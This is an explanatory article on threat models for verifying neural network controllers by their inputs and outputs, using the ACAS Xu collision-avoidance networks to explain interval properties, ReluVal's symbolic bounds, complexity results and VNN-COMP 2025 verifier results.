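# Threat models for verifying neural network controllers by their inputs and outputs

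## Neural network controllers and what verification proves about them

A neural network controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. For example, a controller might take the distance and direction of a nearby aircraft as input and output a command to turn left. Verifying a controller means proving, by computation on the network's weights, that no input in a stated region produces a forbidden output. Such proofs are in demand because engineers fit the weights to examples without writing down the rule that the finished network follows, and working out that rule from thousands of weights is infeasible in practice.

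Every proof of this kind covers only some adversaries. A threat model specifies which ones by describing the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the adversary that a system's makers claim it is safe against. Sensor noise and bad luck also count as adversaries, because the analysis treats them as if an opponent had chosen them.

### The control loop and the network inside it

In a control loop, sensors measure the plant (the physical system together with its laws of motion), a controller turns the measurements into a command, and the command changes how the plant moves. The cycle then repeats. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls a loop with a network in it a "neural feedback loop" and explains that it is distinctively difficult because the network's output at one step influences its input at the next. He also observes that many of the uncertainties in such a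 system, including noisy sensors, imperfect position estimates and deliberate attacks on the sensing, enter at the network's input. The input is therefore a natural place to begin.

Taken out of the loop, the network is a fixed function $f$. In a feedforward network, the only kind needed here, values pass through a sequence of layers and never return to an earlier one. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

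$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad f(x) = z_n,$$

where $W_i$ is a matrix of weights, $b_i$ a vector of constants, and $\sigma_i$ a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice in the hidden layers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, t)$: it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero.

A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, computes $|x|$, which has two straight pieces that meet at zero. A network with 300 hidden units, each either active or inactive, has up to $2^{300}$ activation patterns, and each pattern that occurs has its own linear function. Many patterns never occur, but there can still be so many that checking every piece in turn is impractical. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved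 in *Reluplex*, which introduced the verifier of the same name, that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

The same piecewise-linear structure makes decisions fragile. A controller that picks from a short list of commands usually computes a score for each and takes the best, so the decision changes where the top two scores cross. The size of the input change needed to reach a crossing depends on the slopes. Within one linear piece, an opponent who may shift every coordinate by $\delta$ can choose the shifts so that they all move the gap between two scores in the same direction, changing it by $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute slopes of that gap. Random errors of the same size partly cancel. Training determines the scores only near a finite set of examples, so between them a crossing may lie where no engineer would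 have put it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that someone has designed to make a machine learning system produce wrong outputs. Much of the research on them concerns images, where the change can be too slight for a person to notice. For a controller, the equivalent is a small error in a measured angle that changes the output from "strong left" to "clear of conflict".

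### ACAS Xu, the running example

An aircraft collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues advisories to the aircraft that carries the system, the ownship. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how two collisions in California, above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led to mandates that large aircraft carry TCAS, the system now in general use. TCAS uses hand-written rules that project both flight paths forward in a straight line. The rules interact, so a small change to one can affect the collision risk and the number of needless alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

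Its successor family, ACAS X, starts from a probabilistic model of encounters instead. Designers set penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts, and dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from the end of an encounter, computes a score for each advisory in each situation. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Many of these climb and descend more slowly than airliners, so ACAS Xu also issues horizontal advisories. The neural networks handle only the horizontal advisories.

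Seven quantities describe an encounter:

| Symbol | Meaning | Role in the prototype networks |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | continuous input |
| $\theta$ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | continuous input |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | continuous input |
| $v_{own}$ | speed of the ownship | continuous input |
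| $v_{int}$ | speed of the intruder | continuous input |
| $\tau$ | time until loss of vertical separation | discretised; selects the network |
| $a_{prev}$ | previous advisory | discretised; selects the network |

The output is five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3.0. In the version that Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. In the earlier literature, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses the opposite convention, choosing the highest.

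The networks were developed to save storage. Julian and his co-authors started from a score table with 120 million grid points and five scores at each, 600 million numbers in all. The table took up more than 2 GB, even after the raw output of the dynamic programming had been thinned by a factor of 180. Modern hardware can easily store 2 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and they judged that something under 120 MB would fit the older avionics. A neural network trained to imitate the table needed 2.4 MB. To speed up lookups, the developers then replaced the single network with an array of 45, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and five outputs, and together they occupy less than 3 MB.

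The table's scores were easier to imitate than its decisions, because in many states the best and second-best advisories score almost the same and a tiny numerical error can reverse their order. With the usual squared-error training, Julian and colleagues found that the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. A training penalty that weighed order-reversing errors more heavily raised this to 90 to 94%. In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most of their measures of safety and efficiency, which they attributed to the network smoothing over the jumps between grid points. Adversarial examples still tend to occur near such close scores. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one of the 45 networks and found that, at the largest distance they tried, two had a neighbour that produced a different advisory.

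The 45 networks are a research prototype, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe as an early one. The adopted standard uses an older approach. In *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, the scope of the algorithm volume refers to optimised lookup tables and does not mention neural networks. The American edition of the standard, DO-386, also dates from December 2020. Five years later, a status report from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2025), still listed that edition as the one its new order on detect-and-avoid equipment would reference. The order took effect in February 2026, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. Researchers have continued to work on replacing the tables, which *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*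 calls an "emerging trend", treating certification as a problem to be solved. Proofs about the 45 networks are thus results about a much-studied test case and not a safety record for aircraft in service.

### The verification question

Given a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of outputs, the question is whether

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

holds for every $x$ without exception. A claim of this form is an input-output property. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the vocabulary of software engineering: $X$ is the pre-condition and $Y$ the post-condition. For ACAS Xu, $X$ might hold all encounters with the intruder close and almost straight ahead, usually written as one interval for each input variable, and $Y$ all score vectors in which some turn scores lower than clear of conflict. The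 property then reads: in such an encounter, the network never advises that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

The claim concerns one evaluation of the network. Whether the two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter is a closed-loop property that depends on both the network and the plant.

Even for one evaluation, a proof about $f$ has to match the way the system uses $f$. Julian and his co-authors explain that ACAS Xu handles sensor error by forming several weighted guesses at the true state and choosing the advisory with the best weighted score, which here is the lowest. If two guesses have equal weight, clear of conflict might score 1 in both, while left scores 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and right scores 10 and then 0. A turn wins in each state, but clear of conflict wins on the averages, with 1 against 5 for each turn. So "never clear of conflict", proved for single states,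 does not carry over to the averaged decision. "Always strong right" does carry over if every guess lies in $X$, because an advisory that scores best in each state also scores best in any weighted average. Real encounters may never produce a pair of guesses like the one above, but ruling such pairs out takes an argument beyond the proof.

A verifier can answer that the property holds, that it fails, or that it reached no conclusion. If the property fails, a good verifier also returns a counterexample, a concrete $x$ in $X$ with $f(x)$ outside $Y$, which anyone can check by running the network once. Engineers had already noticed in simulation that an ACAS Xu network disagreed with the lookup table. Reluplex confirmed the disagreement by finding a counterexample, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

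A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing a set that contains all possible outputs and perhaps others. For example, if two hidden units both compute $\max(0, x)$ and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, a verifier that tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each unit finds that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. This verifier is sound because its bounds include every possible output, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5.

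Exact methods avoid false doubts about whether a property holds, but they take longer to run. When Reluplex checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, it finished on 41, taking an average of more than two and a half hours each, and timed out on the other four.

Testing takes far less work than verification. Before the neural networks were introduced, the safety case for ACAS X rested partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues object that no number of samples can rule out a fault between them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. With 1.5 million trials, the chance is about 0.15%. But an adversary who searches for the failing input instead of sampling at random may find it quickly, however rare it is under ordinary conditions. A proof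 over $X$ covers every input in $X$, including that one.

This objection applies only partly to the table, which, unlike a network, has a list of entries to go through. Between grid points the table uses the nearest entry, so a computer can in principle go through all 120 million entries and list every decision the table can give for a single state.

### Threat models

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong output or a particular one, such as making a detector classify a malicious program as harmless. Capabilities are what the adversary may change and by how much. Knowledge is what the adversary has seen of the system, from nothing to every weight.

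Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and without one a claim of robustness is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Suppose a manufacturer calls its collision avoidance network robust and says no more. A critic finds an input at which a small error in the intruder's bearing removes a needed turn. The manufacturer can reply that no real sensor errs by so much, and since it never stated a limit, no experiment can prove it wrong. If the claim instead means robustness against anyone and anything, it is trivially false, because an attacker with access to the computer can overwrite the weights. Once the manufacturer states a limit, a single counterexample within it refutes the claim. An attack outside the limit does not refute the claim, but Carlini and colleagues say it may still be well worth publishing, since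 it can show that the guarantee is of little practical use.

An input-output property defines a threat model in this sense, though verification papers do not always call it one. The adversary can cause any input in $X$ and none outside it, and its goal is an output outside $Y$. The adversary's knowledge does not matter, because the proof covers every $x$ in $X$ regardless of how the adversary found it. The guarantee therefore holds even against someone with a full copy of the network. This satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

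To guard against false radio signals, EUROCAE's standard for ACAS Xu requires the system to verify another aircraft's broadcast position independently, by radar or by interrogating its transponder, before acting on it. The standard treats other forms of cyber-attack as out of scope and leaves them to the manufacturers. A proof about $f$ is similarly limited because it covers only that function. If an attacker alters the weights, the controller computes a different function, and the proof no longer applies.

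## An adversary who may choose any input within bounds

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who flies the intruder aircraft and never touches the collision avoidance system's computer. Normally the network advises the ownship to turn left and the two aircraft miss each other, but suppose that at a few angles of approach it wrongly advises a right turn. An attacker who knows one of those angles can cause a collision by approaching at that angle.

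In Wang and colleagues' threat model, each input variable has an interval, and the attacker may pick any value inside it. If the intruder can fly no faster than 500 mph, for example, the attacker may pick any speed from 0 to 500 mph. The property specifies the intervals and the correct outputs, and the attacker wins if any permitted choice leads to an incorrect output. Their verifier, ReluVal, searches for such a choice and either returns one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

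One of the ACAS Xu properties they checked, which Katz and colleagues wrote for Reluplex, concerns a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. For every combination of values in these ranges, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the best score.

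### Intervals compared with the norm ball

Research on adversarial images mostly uses a different input region. It starts from a particular image $x_0$ and lets the attacker move a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from it. The property is local robustness, which requires the decision to stay the same:

$$\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decision}(x) = \mathrm{decision}(x_0).$$

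The subscript $p$ determines how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$ the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and with $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance. The inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input form a norm ball, which is a rough substitute for the set of inputs that look the same to a person.

A ball has one radius for all inputs. This is reasonable for pixels, which all measure brightness on the same scale. But some inputs of ACAS Xu are in feet and others are in radians, and a change of 0.06 is a visible turn in radians but less than an inch in feet. Engineers can rescale the inputs first, but then the scaling factors determine how far the attacker may change each one. Writing those limits as an interval for each input is clearer.

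A ball also needs a starting input. A proof about the ball around $x_0$ does not apply to encounters outside it, and if the network is wrong at $x_0$, the proof only shows that it is wrong throughout the ball. An interval property has no starting input and directly specifies which outputs are acceptable. Someone therefore has to know what is acceptable across the whole region, which engineers often do even when they cannot say what the hidden units should compute. The best advisory varies within a large region, so a property will often forbid a bad advisory instead of requiring a particular one. A property may also constrain a score instead of the decision. For example, another ACAS Xu property requires the score for clear of conflict to stay at or below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship.

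With $p = \infty$, the ball is a set of equally wide intervals centred on $x_0$, so ReluVal can check it too. On a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, Wang and colleagues proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by up to 1, and 721 when each could change by up to 2. A Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ fits inside the same intervals, so a proof for the intervals also covers that ball. A counterexample found in the intervals may lie outside the ball, because the corners of the box are $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This factor is 2.2 for five inputs and 28 for 784.

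An attacker who alters an image leaves the scene unchanged, so the correct output stays the same. The pilot of the intruder aircraft changes the scene itself, and the network receives accurate measurements of a real and dangerous encounter. Intervals can describe either attacker, but the property's author has to know which one is meant, because when a measurement is falsified, the correct output still depends on the true state.

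### Why the attacker's knowledge does not matter

Because the proof covers every input in $X$, it holds whatever the attacker knows and however long the attacker computes. Few security guarantees are this strong. Everyday encryption is safe only while breaking it takes too long, and a faster algorithm could change that. Testing against known attacks gives even weaker assurance, since it can't include attacks not yet invented.

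The attacker's knowledge still matters outside the proof. An attacker who learns how to forge the ownship's speed reading may be able to produce inputs outside $X$, and the verifier then has to enlarge $X$ to include them. If the property is false, the attacker's chance of finding a failing input depends heavily on what they know about the network.

### The objection that this attacker is too strong

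Real attackers often do not know the exact input that the network will receive. Someone who prints a sticker for a road sign must choose one pattern that works from many distances and in many kinds of light. An attacker who can see each input before choosing how to change it is much stronger, and a network may fail against that attacker while being reasonably safe against the person with the sticker.

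Work on input-relational properties addresses this objection. These properties concern several runs of the network at once and require the attacker's change to be the same in all of them. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a set $D$ of possible changes, such a property might say:

$$\text{for every } \delta \in D,\; f(x_i + \delta) \in Y_i \text{ for at least } k \text{ of the } n \text{ inputs.}$$

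Suppose a hostile transmitter adds the same error, of up to 2 degrees in either direction, to every bearing that passing aircraft measure. In one encounter the network gives a wrong advisory only if the error is above +1 degree, and in another only if it is below −1 degree. A verifier that checks the encounters separately finds a counterexample for each, so it verifies neither. But no single error causes a wrong advisory in both, so a relational proof with $k = 1$ succeeds.

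The objection applies only when a proof fails. If all inputs are safe against every change in $D$, they are also safe when the attacker has to use the same change throughout. Assuming too strong an attacker cannot make an unsafe network pass, but it can waste computing time and lead engineers to reject or retrain a network that would have been good enough.

How much the objection matters depends on the system. For a filter that scans millions of uploaded images, it is useful to know what share of them one pattern can get past it. For collision avoidance, a guarantee that the attacker can spoil only one of two encounters is not very reassuring. It is also realistic to assume that the attacker knows the input fairly well, because an intruder's pilot can watch the ownship and adjust. Sensor noise can produce a bad value by chance, without any attacker. The stronger attacker therefore seems the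 right one to assume for ACAS Xu, while the objection still holds for printed patterns. Relational proofs are also harder because the verifier has to track several runs of the network together.

### How ReluVal computes its bounds

Wang and colleagues explain their method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, the distance $x$ to an intruder and the angle $y$ of its approach, and two hidden ReLU units. The output is a steering angle:

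$$f(x, y) = \max(0,\, 2x + 3y) - \max(0,\, x + y).$$

The attacker may choose any $x$ in $[4, 6]$ and any $y$ in $[1, 5]$. The property is that the steering angle is at most 20.

The simplest approach carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. Since $2x$ lies in $[8, 12]$ and $3y$ in $[3, 15]$, the first hidden unit lies in $[11, 27]$. The second lies in $[5, 11]$. The smallest difference these bounds allow is $11 - 11 = 0$ and the largest is $27 - 5 = 22$, so the output lies in $[0, 22]$. This does not prove the property, because 22 is more than 20.

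No input gives 22, however. The first unit reaches 27 only at $x = 6$, $y = 5$, while the second falls to 5 only at $x = 4$, $y = 1$. The calculation lost track of the fact that both units depend on the same two numbers. ReluVal's main remedy is to carry expressions in $x$ and $y$ instead of numbers for as long as possible. Both hidden units are positive everywhere in the region, so both ReLUs pass their values through unchanged, and the output is

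$$(2x + 3y) - (x + y) = x + 2y,$$

which lies in $[6, 16]$. This range is exact, and it proves the property.

The other remedy is to cut the region in two and treat each half separately. Even with plain numbers, one cut at $y = 3$ is enough:

| Method | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | At most 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals, whole region | $[11, 27]$ | $[5, 11]$ | $[0, 22]$ | not proved |
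| Plain intervals, $y$ in $[1, 3]$ | $[11, 21]$ | $[5, 9]$ | $[2, 16]$ | proved |
| Plain intervals, $y$ in $[3, 5]$ | $[17, 27]$ | $[7, 11]$ | $[6, 20]$ | proved |
| Symbolic intervals, whole region | $2x + 3y$ | $x + y$ | $[6, 16]$ | proved |

Together the two halves give $[2, 20]$. Cutting $x$ at 5 instead would have left an upper bound of 21 for the half with larger $x$, so the property would have remained unproven. ReluVal chooses which input to cut by estimating each input's influence, which it does by multiplying the width of the input's interval by the steepest slope of the output in that direction. Here that gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ for $x$ and $4 \times 2 = 8$ for $y$, so it cuts $y$. Wang and colleagues report that choosing cuts this way reduced running time by up to 96% compared with taking the inputs in turn.

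If both intervals are cut into $N$ equal parts, plain intervals give an upper bound of $16 + 6/N$, which is 22 without cuts, 19 with two parts each, and 17.5 with four. Wang and colleagues prove that in general the excess shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$, so enough cuts bring the bounds as close to the true values as desired. But plain intervals can never prove that the toy network's output is at most 16, though it is, because their bound stays above 16 for every $N$. The number of pieces also grows quickly. Ten parts for each of five inputs make 100,000 pieces, and a single cut through each of 784 pixels makes $2^{784}$.

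ReLUs cause difficulty when their input can be negative or positive. If $y$ starts at −4 instead of 1, $2x + 3y$ ranges from −4 to 27. The first hidden unit then equals $2x + 3y$ in part of the region and zero in the rest, so no single linear expression describes it. ReluVal instead uses only the constant bounds 0 and 27 for that unit. The upper bound on the output becomes 27, although the true maximum is still 16.

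ReluVal then tests the midpoint of the region in case it is a counterexample. The midpoint $(5, 0.5)$ gives an output of 6, which satisfies the property, so ReluVal splits the region at $y = 0.5$ and repeats the analysis on each half. In the upper half both units are positive and the output is at most 16. In the lower half the first unit is at most 13.5 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 13.5. Both bounds satisfy the property, so it holds over the whole region. On larger networks ReluVal bounds, tests and splits many times, and it can spread the pieces over many processors because they are independent. It also rounds each bound outwards to protect the proof from rounding errors.

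If the attacker can choose $y$ up to 8 in the original region, the input $(6, 8)$ gives hidden units of 36 and 14 and an output of 22. This exceeds the same limit of 20 as before, and it is a real violation that no better method of calculation can remove. Only the region has changed, and the property still holds as long as $y$ is at most 7. Calling this network verified therefore means little without stating how large $y$ may be, and that bound has to be justified by knowledge of real intruders.

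ReluVal can also report which parts of a region are safe. For one ACAS Xu network, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs, let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet, and required the advisory "strong right". After dividing the range into more than 260,000 pieces, ReluVal found no violations up to about 6,402 feet and some beyond that. Engineers can use these results to decide where the network needs retraining or a backup, but an attacker could also use them to find unsafe inputs.

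### Searching for attacks and proving that none exist

Searching for a counterexample takes less computation than proving that none exists. A gradient-based attack starts from some input, called a seed, computes which small change would push the output furthest towards a violation, makes that change, and repeats. It can get stuck where no small change helps even though a violation exists elsewhere, so whether it finds one depends on the seed.

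Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack of this kind on 40 ACAS Xu properties that have counterexamples. The attack found counterexamples for 6 of the properties with 10 random seeds, 10 with 20 seeds, 17 with 30, 21 with 40, and 24 with 50. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40. An engineer who relied on the attack with 50 seeds would have wrongly concluded that 16 of these properties held.

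The comparison somewhat understates the attack's effectiveness. Its success was still rising steadily at 50 seeds, and the network is small enough that trying thousands would have been practical. ReluVal's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because compiling a set of violated properties already requires some method that can find the violations.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest in which verifiers run on the same problems under the same time limits. One entrant, SobolBox, spreads sample points evenly over the region, improves the most promising ones, and then judges whether the property holds, without proving it. Of 47 violated ACAS Xu properties, it found counterexamples for 43, gave no answer on three, and wrongly declared one safe. For an engineer, that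 is a good result from a search that takes little compute, but an attacker who searches harder could find and exploit the violation that SobolBox missed in the property it called safe.

### How hard the proofs are

Katz and colleagues showed that verification is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a large family of hard problems, including 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of test networks that encode such problems with one hidden layer.

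The encoding is simple enough to sketch. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, a hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1 - c)),$$

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. An attacker might cheat by choosing values such as 0.5, so two further hidden units for each variable compute $\max(0, a) - \max(0, 2a - 1)$, which is zero only when $a$ is exactly 0 or 1. A second output adds these up. An input that brings the first output to 1 and the second to 0 exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Finding that input, or proving that there is none, is then a verification question.

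NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks of moderate size are often much easier to verify. The best verifiers exploit this with branch-and-bound, which computes bounds on a region, splits the region into cases if the bounds are too loose, and repeats. ReluVal's cycle is an early version. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the strongest tools now combine branch-and-bound with better linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

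The improvement lies in how these tools treat a ReLU whose input $t$ may have either sign. Where ReluVal falls back on two numbers, they use two straight lines. If $t$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \max(0, t) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the toy network with $y$ starting at −4, the first hidden unit has $l = -4$ and $u = 27$. The upper line then gives

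$$f(x, y) \;\le\; \frac{27\,(2x + 3y + 4)}{31} - (x + y) \;=\; \frac{23x + 50y + 108}{31},$$

which is at most 16, the exact maximum, at $x = 6$, $y = 5$. ReluVal's bound was 27. No cut is necessary this time, though on deeper networks the lines are rarely so lucky. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, adjusts slopes such as $\alpha$ automatically to tighten the final bound.

When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split an input interval, as ReluVal does, or split on a hidden unit by treating $t \ge 0$ and $t \le 0$ as separate cases. Within each case that unit is exactly linear. With 300 hidden units there could be $2^{300}$ cases, but good bounds usually let the verifier settle whole groups of them at once. The order of the splits strongly affects how many cases remain, and researchers are still working on how to choose it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network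 Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for adding lookahead to any branch-and-bound verifier, so that it tries out possible splits before committing to one.

### Current results on ACAS Xu

The 2025 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems. Four properties apply to all 45 networks, and six more apply to one network each. The tools had 116 seconds for each problem.

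| Tool | Proved (of 139 that hold) | Counterexample found (of 47 violated) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 |
| SobolBox (sampling, no proofs) | 118 declared safe | 43 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 |

Most of the solved problems took far less than the time limit. In the first part of the list of timings that Kaulen and colleagues published, α,β-CROWN typically needed six to nine seconds, of which about six appear to be start-up time. nnenum usually needed one to three seconds, but occasionally took about a minute. In 2017, Reluplex averaged hours per network on one property. In 2018, ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gain varied enormously. It was barely faster on one property, and on another it took a tenth of a second where Reluplex took 43 minutes.

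Some of the progress since then comes from hardware. The competition's machines had up to 64 virtual processors or a graphics processor, while ReluVal's server had 16 cores. Developers have also had years to tune their tools on these same 45 networks. For another of the competition's problem sets, the designers took older problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrote the networks so that they compute the same functions but have more ReLUs whose sign is uncertain. The best tool solved 78% of these problems. Such a rewrite doesn't change the attacker's options or the outputs, but it may make the proof too hard to find.

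Bugs in the verifiers more directly threaten the claim that no input fails. One problem set contained 50 properties, all false, with counterexamples that the designers had hidden from ordinary searches. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, which is unsurprising because its own team designed the set. NeuralSAT made no such error on ACAS Xu, and its 139 proofs there are easier to trust because three other tools proved all of the same properties.

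## Why properties are stated over inputs and outputs

The ACAS Xu properties mention distances, angles, speeds and scores, but none of the 300 hidden units that compute the scores. Wang and colleagues briefly explain in their threat model that a neural network's decision logic is often opaque even to its designers. This makes it hard to write a complete specification of the network's internal states, so properties of its inputs and outputs suit it better. The argument assumes that nobody can say what the hidden units should compute, but that people know the right decision in some situations. The first assumption holds up well, but the second causes more trouble in practice.

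### The argument from opacity

In ordinary software, programmers divide a task into named steps. TCAS projects both flight paths forward in a straight line, so its code presumably has a variable for the time until the aircraft are closest. An engineer can specify the correct value of that variable for any two flight paths and check it separately from the advisory, which helps to find the faulty step if the advisory is wrong. Code reviews, modular design and manual proofs all rely on reading a program as a series of such steps. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that these methods do not work for neural networks.

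Some standard requirements on programs also apply to neural networks, but they don't help much. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions termination and freedom from deadlock as natural requirements for a program, and adds that it may be unclear what correctness means for a network. A feedforward network always terminates because it performs a fixed sequence of calculations, so proving termination doesn't show whether its advice is good.

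Wang and colleagues use a crash avoidance system for cars to illustrate the difficulty. If another vehicle approaches from the right, the car should steer left. Any driver knows this, but even the network's designer can't say what a particular hidden unit should output.

Part of the reason is that no single correct output exists. The toy network from ReluVal computes $\max(0, 2x + 3y) - \max(0, x + y)$. Halving the first unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weight gives

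$$2\max(0,\; x + 1.5y) - \max(0,\; x + y),$$

which is the same function, although the first unit now outputs half as much as before. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 50 units, the size used in the ACAS Xu networks, has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ orderings. Training could produce any of these versions. A specification that fixed the value of each hidden unit would accept one version and reject the others, even though they all issue identical commands.

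People do agree on the right command in some encounters. If an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead and closing fast, "clear of conflict" is wrong, and an engineer can say so without knowing anything about the network. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) calls such statements partial specifications, meaning that they are necessary conditions for a system to be correct. A network that satisfies all of them can still give bad advice in encounters they don't cover.

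### The proof still uses the weights

The property constrains only the input and output variables, but the verifier also has to account for the hidden units. Reluplex represents each hidden unit by two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. It writes the connections between layers as linear equations and looks for a solution that violates the property, at first without enforcing the ReLU rule that links each unit's two variables. It then repairs the units that break the rule. If a unit still breaks the rule after several repairs, Reluplex treats its active and inactive states as separate cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

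The property refers only to the network's inputs and outputs, but the proof also depends on its internals. Engineers who retrain a network can keep the same property, but they have to run the verifier again because the weights have changed. They can also test the property on the lookup table, which has no hidden units.

The standard file formats also put the network in one file and the constraints on its inputs and outputs in another, written in a format called VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises VNN-LIB for handling only one network at a time, which is awkward for properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same one.

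### Region rules, local robustness and global robustness

| Property | What it requires | What its author must supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for a region | Every input in $X$ gives an output in $Y$ | A region and its acceptable outputs | Every input outside $X$ |
| Local robustness | The decision stays the same within $\delta$ of $x_0$ | A point and a radius | Whether that decision is right, and all other points |
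| Global robustness | Inputs within $\delta$ of each other get scores within $\epsilon$ | A region, $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ | Whether any decision is right |

Robustness can be specified without knowing which outputs are acceptable, whereas a rule for a region of inputs requires that knowledge. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* presents robustness as desirable for every network. But a network that gave "clear of conflict" the same winning score in every encounter would be perfectly robust while being useless for avoiding collisions.

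The same paper describes a further drawback of local robustness, which is that no single radius suits every point. The network should tolerate a large error for an encounter deep inside the region where "strong left" is right. It may tolerate almost none near the boundary between "strong left" and "weak left", which is acceptable because the network has to switch somewhere.

For the same reason, it makes no sense to require the same decision for every pair of nearby inputs. Suppose an engineer gradually changes an encounter in which the network advises left into one in which it advises right. The advisory changes somewhere along the way, and there are inputs on either side of the change that are as close together as one likes. Only a network that always gives the same advisory could pass. Global robustness therefore compares scores instead of decisions. For all $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a region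 $D$, it requires

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f_a(x_1) - f_a(x_2)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every advisory } a,$$

where $f_a$ is the score for advisory $a$.

Such a proof would be useful in flight. If the best advisory at $x_1$ leads every other by at least $2\epsilon$, no input in $D$ within $\delta$ of $x_1$ can change the decision, because the best score worsens by less than $\epsilon$ and any rival improves by less than $\epsilon$. The onboard computer could therefore identify decisions that are safe from input errors within $\delta$ by checking the gap between the best two scores.

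To check global robustness, Reluplex joins two copies of the network, gives each its own input, and searches for two inputs that are close together but have very different scores. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. The search also covers a much larger region than the neighbourhood of one point, so fewer units have a fixed sign. In 2017 Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. The specification languages allow only one network, so researchers merge the copies into a single file. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes this workaround.

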